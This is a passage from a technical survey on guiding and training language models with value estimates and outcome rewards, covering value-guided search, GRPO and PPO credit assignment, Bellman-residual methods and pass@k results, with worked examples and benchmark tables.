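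The guarantee requires many moves. When the values are accurate, the walk is as likely to delete a token as to add one, so it drifts back and forth. Even an improved version takes on the order of T² moves, which is about a million for 1,000 tokens, or 400 for 20 longer blocks. The number of moves also grows with the error, and the strongest theorem requires every estimate to be within a constant factor of the true value. An estimate of 0.01 for a true value of 0.001 has a tiny squared error but is wrong by a factor of 10. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a bound on additive error is not enough for any efficient algorithm.

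The experiments with VGB were small. When Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB came closer to the right mix of lengths than steering without backtracking did, but no closer to the right mix of object types. Later papers, including *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026), extend the method to other generators. In *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026), which covers continuous data, larger verifier errors slowed the method but didn't change the distribution it reached.

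Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026), in *Caterpillar of Thoughts*, prove that a decoder needs to backtrack only one step at a time if it knows, for each prefix, how many more steps an optimal search would need on average. The decoder keeps the best prefix so far, samples a next step, and discards that step unless it is an improvement. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, this takes 40 sampled steps on average, while sampling whole responses takes about a million attempts. No efficient algorithm exists if the estimates contain small errors chosen adversarially. On the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, a more error-tolerant version solved 81% of problems in the better of two runs, compared with 74% for Tree of Thoughts, and used about a fifth fewer tokens.

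Instead of backtracking, a decoder can keep several partial responses at once. Sequential Monte Carlo extends N partial responses in parallel, then copies those whose estimated value has risen and drops those whose value has fallen. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the value estimates are good enough on average, the sampling error of sequential Monte Carlo shrinks in proportion to T/√N, where T is the number of rounds. Increasing N adds no rounds, because the work within each round runs in parallel. But even with perfect values, the standard version needs at least on the order of √T partial responses to sample accurately.

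With N = 32, sequential Monte Carlo beat best-of-32 on most MATH500 problems. But more accurate value estimates did not lead to more correct answers, and less accurate ones often did better. This is a problem for this whole line of theory, whose theorems describe how closely a decoder matches a target distribution. Golowich and colleagues accept that predicting accuracy on mathematics may need a different approach.

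### Guiding long reasoning

Reasoning models generate thousands of tokens before they answer, which makes steps hard to define and labels for each step expensive. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, avoided both problems by cutting responses at random points. For each of about 45,000 mathematics problems, they collected 14 responses from four models of different sizes. The smallest model generated new endings from four random points in each response, giving 56 endings per problem. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter network to predict, at each token of these endings, whether the answer would be correct, incorrect or unfinished.

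The search extends each partial response with two blocks of 4,096 tokens, keeps the more promising continuations, and finally takes a majority vote weighted by value. These are the average scores of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on four high-school competitions, with a budget of 256 responses:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 39.7% |
| Vote weighted by the value network | 43.2% |
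| Search and weighted vote | 45.7% |
| Same search with Math-Shepherd | 41.6% |
| Same search with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 40.2% |

Weighting the final vote accounts for more than half of the six-point gain over majority voting, and search adds the other 2.5 points. The low scores of the two process reward models don't show which kind of label is better, since Wang and colleagues suspect that neither model was trained on such long reasoning.

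The network can score every token, but it worked best with blocks of 4,096 tokens, and smaller blocks lowered accuracy. The guided responses averaged 11,219 tokens, so the search made about three choices in each. This fits the theory of compounding errors, because fewer choices give the decoder fewer chances to follow a bad estimate.

The benefit shrank when the same network guided stronger models. Search guided by the network beat majority voting by 5.9 points with a 7-billion-parameter model but by only 1.4 points with a 14-billion-parameter one. On AIME 2025, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 59.6% with search and 67.0% with majority voting. The network had learned to predict how often the 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeds, and a stronger model can recover from prefixes where the smaller one would fail.

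*KARL* (2026) applies value-guided search to agents that gather knowledge as they work. Its 4-billion-parameter value network learns from the agent's own attempts, so its estimates apply to the policy it guides. The training loss excludes tokens the agent didn't write, such as text returned by a tool. At each step, the search follows the candidate with the highest predicted chance of success.

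## Training the policy on outcome rewards

Training on outcome rewards changes the language model's weights so that ordinary sampling picks better tokens, whereas a value network has to guide the decoder for every answer. The look-ahead takes place during training, when the model writes complete responses and a verifier scores them. If a million training responses made one sample as good as best-of-8, every later answer would need seven fewer samples. After about 143,000 answers, the samples saved would equal the number used in training, not counting the compute needed to update the weights.

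### The policy gradient

Training adjusts the weights θ to raise the expected reward:

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) R(x, y)

The sum has far too many terms to compute, but we can estimate its gradient from samples. The derivative of log π is the derivative of π divided by π, so ∇π_θ = π_θ ∇log π_θ. Therefore

∇J = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) R(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y | x) = E[R(x, y) Σ_t ∇log π_θ(y_t | s_t)]

The last step uses the chain rule of probability to split the response's probability into token probabilities. In practice, a program samples a response, computes its reward, and makes each token in the response more likely by an amount proportional to that reward. The program doesn't need to differentiate the reward, so the verifier can be a unit test or a proof checker.

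Subtracting a baseline b from the reward makes the estimate less noisy. At any prefix s, the sum Σ_a π_θ(a | s) ∇log π_θ(a | s) equals ∇Σ_a π_θ(a | s), which is 0 because the probabilities always add up to 1. Replacing R with R − b therefore leaves the average gradient unchanged, as long as b doesn't depend on the token. If b is V^π(s), then R − b for each token averages to that token's advantage.

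In our worked tree, suppose the weights are simply the logits at each prefix. The derivative for a logit is then the probability of reaching the prefix, times the probability of the token, times its advantage:

- B as the first token: 1 × 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105
- C after A: 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.063
- C after B: 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.072

Each update is a small step of policy improvement. C's advantage is more than twice as large after A as after B, but the update reinforces C less after A because the model rarely writes it there.

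### One credit for the whole response

GRPO samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and gives every token of response i the same multiplier:

A_i = (R_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

If two of eight responses are correct, each token in those two gets an advantage of +1.73 and each token in the other six gets −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the prompt contributes nothing. For a prompt that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, 99.2% of groups of eight contribute nothing.

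The group mean includes the response's own reward, so it does depend on the tokens. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) points out that this does little harm. Before the division by the standard deviation, subtracting the group mean gives the same multipliers as subtracting the average reward of the other responses, apart from a constant factor of (G − 1)/G.

Suppose a model solves a problem half the time. In one response it writes that 7 × 8 = 54, which lowers its chance of success to 0.2, but then corrects the error and reaches the right answer. The table shows the credit for each part of the response, counted as one step, under three rules, leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

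| Part of the response | Chance of success afterwards | Reward minus group mean | Reward minus value before the step | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "7 × 8 = 54" | 0.2 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| "Wait, that is wrong" | 0.6 | +0.5 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| "7 × 8 = 56" | 0.9 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| The final answer | 1 | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

GRPO reinforces the mistake as much as the correction. Such errors in credit cancel over many responses, as in the worked tree, but this can be slow. If a token changes a chance of success near 0.5 by only 0.01, the typical error takes about 2,500 samples to shrink to the size of the effect. The model will almost never write the same prefix that often, so the network has to generalize across similar prefixes for the errors to average out.

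### Why critics have disappointed

A critic is a value network that helps with training and plays no part in writing answers. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard method before GRPO, a setting λ determines how much the credit relies on the critic. Let δ_t be the change in the critic's estimate at token t, with the true reward as the last value. The credit is

Â_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

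The sum equals R − V̂(s_t) at λ = 1 and the change δ_t at λ = 0, which are the last two columns of the table. At λ = 1, training reinforces the mistake in this response even with a perfect critic, because the critic only supplies a better baseline. Giving each step the correct sign requires a lower λ, which makes training depend on the critic's estimates.

Critics take a lot of memory and compute, since the usual critic is a second copy of the language model. They can also be hard to tune. At λ = 0.95, the final reward's weight at the start of an 8,192-token response is about 10^−182, so the critic's estimates are the only training signal for early tokens. Venkatraman and colleagues note that *DeepSeek-R1*, which did much to popularize training without critics, compared only λ = 0.95 and λ = 1. In one of their own experiments, lowering λ from 1 to 0.999888, which leaves the final reward about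 40% of its weight at the first token, improved the results significantly.

Zhou and colleagues' statistical analysis of GRPO also offers a theoretical case for doing without a critic. They prove that as training data grow, GRPO performs as well as a method with access to the true value function. But a group mean approximates only the value of the prompt, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from knowing the values of later prefixes.

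The most direct evidence against ordinary critics comes from *TPPO*, in which Wang and colleagues compared critics' estimates with measured values. At five checkpoints during the training of Qwen3-8B-Base, they took eight responses to each of 64 prompts and ran 128 rollouts from each of nine points in every response to measure the chance of success. Between neighboring points, the PPO critic's estimate moved in the same direction as the measured value 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, no better than chance. In one response, the measured chance of success fell by 0.99 after the false claim "The only solution is x=0", while the critic's estimate rose by 0.04.

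### A critic that adds up evidence

The TPPO critic uses a relation that follows from Bayes' rule. When the model writes token a, the odds of success change by a factor of

P(a | s, success) / P(a | s, failure)

In our tree, the odds of a correct response are 1 to 3 at the prompt. A begins 28% of correct responses and 84% of wrong ones, so choosing A multiplies the odds by 1/3. They become 1 to 9, a value of 0.1, as before. Multiplying the factors is the same as adding their logarithms, so the TPPO critic outputs one number per token, sums the numbers so far, and converts the total into a probability. It learns from the same final rewards as an ordinary critic.

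These are the average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks, with eight responses per prompt during training:

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.0% | 23.1% |
| PPO | 34.6% | 37.5% |
| GRPO | 35.4% | 38.5% |
| TPPO | 41.6% | 45.9% |

The gains are large, but better tracking of individual changes in value probably explains only part of them. When Wang and colleagues trained different critics for the same fixed policy, the new critic predicted the direction of these changes correctly 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic with the same loss. Leaving out the noisiest measurements raised these figures only to 53.9% and 51.1%. The new critic also estimated the values themselves more accurately at every position tested, which improves the baseline even when the direction of small changes is uncertain.

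Li and colleagues estimate the same factors in *OPPO* without training a critic. They compare each token's probability with and without the correct answer in the prompt. The probability without the answer stands in for the probability given failure, which distorts the result when success is fairly likely. In our tree, even exact probabilities would give B a value of 0.44 instead of 0.60. The method also forces every token's credit to have the same sign as the response's result, so it would still encourage the mistake in our example. It nevertheless improved on GRPO and similar methods by up to 6.0 points on AMC 2023 and 5.2 on AIME 2024.

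### What a critic may see

The policy must solve the problem without help, but the critic can use extra information z, such as the reference answer. The policy gradient with multiplier R − V̂(s, z) stays unbiased if z is independent of the next token given the prefix. For any fixed z, the baseline is then the same for every possible token, so its contribution averages to zero as before.

Under this condition, the critic's input may include the reference answer and other responses to the same prompt, with their rewards, but not the rest of the current response or its reward. A critic given that reward would predict it, so R − V̂ would be 0 for every token and the policy would learn nothing. Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, trained such a critic as a test. Its training loss fell to zero, and its estimates did not correlate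 with those of their main critic.

The permitted information, such as the answer, helps a trained critic because the critic would otherwise have to solve the problem itself and estimate how the policy tends to continue. It wouldn't improve an exact value function, since the prompt and prefix already determine the chance of success under a given policy.

Venkatraman and colleagues tested such critics with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on three kinds of task:

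- For a mixture of short reasoning puzzles, the critic saw the correct answer.
- For questions about a program's inputs and outputs, it saw three other responses and their rewards.
- For Sudoku, where the policy filled in one cell per turn, it saw the solved grid.

The experiments used λ = 1 throughout, so the extra information could help only by reducing noise. The informed critic led to the highest training reward in every setting, ahead of an ordinary critic and, where it was tested, a group mean. The gain was largest for Sudoku, where judging a half-filled grid without the solution means solving much of the puzzle. On the program questions, the informed critic did better than the group mean, and the ordinary critic did slightly worse. The comparison between the two critics is fair, but the group mean used less computation, and each setting had only two or three runs.

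The same paper proposes TETHER, a safer way to introduce a critic. Its baseline is a weighted average of the critic's estimate and the mean reward of the other responses in the group. The critic's weight starts at 0 and rises as its predictions become more accurate than the group mean. TETHER sets the weight for each batch using earlier batches, because fitting it to the current rewards would break the independence condition. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks and the group mean on two, but it did worse than the group mean on Sudoku.

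### Learning from other attempts

Manvi and colleagues rely much more heavily on the critic. They sampled 32 responses to each mathematics problem from Qwen3-1.7B and trained a critic that takes other responses and their rewards as input when it estimates the value of a prefix. To test the critic, they measured values at nine points in each of 16 responses, with eight rollouts per point. In the middle third of a response, its mean squared error was 0.12, compared with 0.29 for an ordinary critic. An error of 0.29 is worse than always predicting 0.5, which could never give an error above 0.25.

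They then trained the policy on 1,024 responses, keeping the critic fixed:

| Method | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.5% | 72.4% |
| GRPO | 19.0% | 79.6% |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0.99 | 17.3% | 78.9% |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0 | 11.5% | 71.5% |
| PPO, informed critic, λ = 0.99 | 16.6% | 79.8% |
| PPO, informed critic, λ = 0 | 29.3% | 84.7% |

At λ = 0, each token's credit is just the change in the critic's estimate. Training with the ordinary critic then gives almost no benefit, while training with the informed critic gives by far the best results. The independence condition doesn't guarantee the informed critic's success. It keeps R − V̂ unbiased however poor the critic is, but credit at λ = 0 is only as good as the critic's estimates.

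GRPO was at a disadvantage in this comparison because the informed critic had been trained on a large collection of earlier responses and, for each of the 1,024 training responses, also received other attempts at the same problem as input. The comparison between the two critics is fairer, since the ordinary critic was trained on the same collection. The experiment covers only one small model and a single round of training. With further rounds, the policy would change and a fixed critic's estimates would become outdated.

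### Fitting the Bellman equation directly

The policy gradient methods above normally need responses from the current policy or a very recent one. GRPO can make several updates from one batch by multiplying each token's credit by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. It clips this ratio to a narrow range around 1, so older responses soon stop being useful. For agents that work on long tasks, generating fresh responses can take most of the training compute.

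Value-based methods instead fit a Bellman equation, which holds for any response regardless of its source. They need no separate network, since a model's logits can serve as soft Q-values. But *ShiQ* reports that applying ordinary Q-learning updates to the logits is ineffective. He et al. also found the direct approach unstable because the learning target drifts as the policy changes, so their method, ROVER, measures Q-values relative to the previous policy.

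Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (TBRM), avoid token-by-token targets. For the optimal policy under a KL penalty, the logit z(s_t, y_t) equals

log π_ref(y_t | s_t) + log Σ_b exp z(s_{t+1}, b)

except at the last token, where R/β replaces the second term. The residual is the difference between the two sides. When we add up the residuals along a response, the intermediate terms combine into log-probabilities, and the loss is the square of the total:

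( log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + log Z_θ(x) − R(x, y)/β )²

Here Z_θ(x) is the sum of exp z_θ(x, a) over all first tokens a. Setting the bracket to zero gives the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. In our tree at β = 0.5, the three terms are 1.05, 0.95 and 2 for the response BC, and −0.95, 0.95 and 0 for AW. They cancel in both cases.

Yuan and colleagues prove that minimizing this loss on data from any other policy leads to a nearly optimal policy, provided that the network can represent the optimal logits and the data cover the prefixes that trained policies visit. The required amount of data depends on how much more often a policy visits a prefix and token than the data source does. In many decision processes, covering these pairs is much easier than covering whole sequences, but when a state contains all the earlier tokens, covering the last state means covering the whole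 response. If a policy gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% higher than the data source does, it writes that response about 21,000 times as often, so the guarantee is much weaker for old data than it first appears.

Their experiments drew fresh responses at every step, so they don't test reuse. These are the averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Method and responses per prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
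|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.8% | 25.8% |
| PPO, 1 response | 32.9% | 41.9% |
| TBRM, 1 response | 33.8% | 42.9% |
| GRPO, 4 responses | 34.6% | 44.1% |
| TBRM, 4 responses | 35.3% | 45.4% |

With equal numbers of responses, TBRM was about one point ahead of both methods. Its practical advantage was greater with one response per prompt, where it came within 1.3 points of GRPO and each training step ran 3.1 times as fast.

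*Soft Policy Optimization* fits essentially the same equation, but estimates the constant for each prompt from 800 base-model responses before training. It does test training on old data. Half the examples for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were correct programs from earlier runs, a larger model and human programmers. On competition programming problems, this version was more likely than PPO to solve a problem at least once in ten attempts, and it also beat a version trained only on new responses. On a single attempt, however, PPO solved 8.4% of problems and the version with old data solved 6.3%. The researchers did not compare the method with GRPO.

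Neither method does much to assign credit within a single response. The gradient of the squared loss multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by the same factor for every token after the first, so training reinforces or discourages a mistake and its later correction equally, as in GRPO. *Soft Policy Optimization* also tried adding measured values at pivotal tokens as targets, which improved the results significantly. Adding the same rollouts as ordinary training responses made no difference.

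*Off-Policy Value-Based Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ReVal, a method that combines a signal for consistency at each step with one for the outcome of the whole response. ReVal stores old responses in a replay buffer and trains on them repeatedly, and it outperformed GRPO on mathematical reasoning. Of the three value-based methods, it is the most direct argument for reusing data that GRPO would discard.

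### Does training find new solutions?

A language model gives some probability to every possible response, so asking whether it can solve a problem only makes sense for a limited number of attempts. Researchers therefore measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models' pass@k before and after reward training. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), they found that training often raised pass@1 but did not raise pass@k for large k, and sometimes lowered it.

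Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves half of the problems with probability 0.5 and the rest with probability 0.02, and training changes these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.001. Pass@1 rises from 26% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 61%.

With a 0/1 reward, the best policy under a KL penalty raises the odds of success by the same factor on every prompt, so this loss must come from how training approaches that policy. If the chance of success on a prompt is 0.02, 85% of GRPO's groups of eight responses contain no correct response and provide no signal, while updates from easier prompts keep changing the shared weights. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds the loss on such prompts, which the base model usually fails but can solve with repeated attempts. The paper proposes a way to preserve those solutions but doesn't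 claim that the method discovers new ones.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* argues that training can go further if it presents problems in a suitable order. A model most needs to learn from problems just beyond its reach, but standard training gets no reward from them. The paper measures progress by whether the model can solve problems after training that it could not solve before, given the same large number of attempts.

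*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest evidence on what training changes. On 120 AIME problems, GRPO training raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then let the base model write, but used the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed. This changed about 4% of the tokens and raised the base model's pass@1 to 18.4%, or 90.5% of the improvement from training. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, was enough to raise it to 13.2%. Pass@1 reached 14.7% when the base model began the same way but used its own top token at the points of disagreement, so most of the benefit came from the trained model's choices, including its opening.

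This supports the view that training mainly redirects abilities the base model already has, but 4% of a typical 6,200-token response is still about 250 tokens. The base model gives each of these borrowed tokens a probability of at most 0.5, because another token is more likely there. It might almost never produce the same series of tokens at these positions by itself, even though it writes everything in between. Only repeated sampling can show whether it would reach the same answer in another way.

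With 256 attempts, the mixed decoder solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%. So single-attempt accuracy can improve with less loss of variety than GRPO training causes, although the mixed decoder runs both models at every step. Some of these successes may be luck, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed uniformly at random would be right at least once in 256 attempts on 23% of the problems. Allowing many attempts therefore favors any model with more varied answers, including the base model.

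Formal proofs don't have this problem. AlphaProof gained more from training than from extra search. This is better evidence that reward training can extend what a model solves within a practical budget, at least when the verifier is reliable and training includes very many problems.
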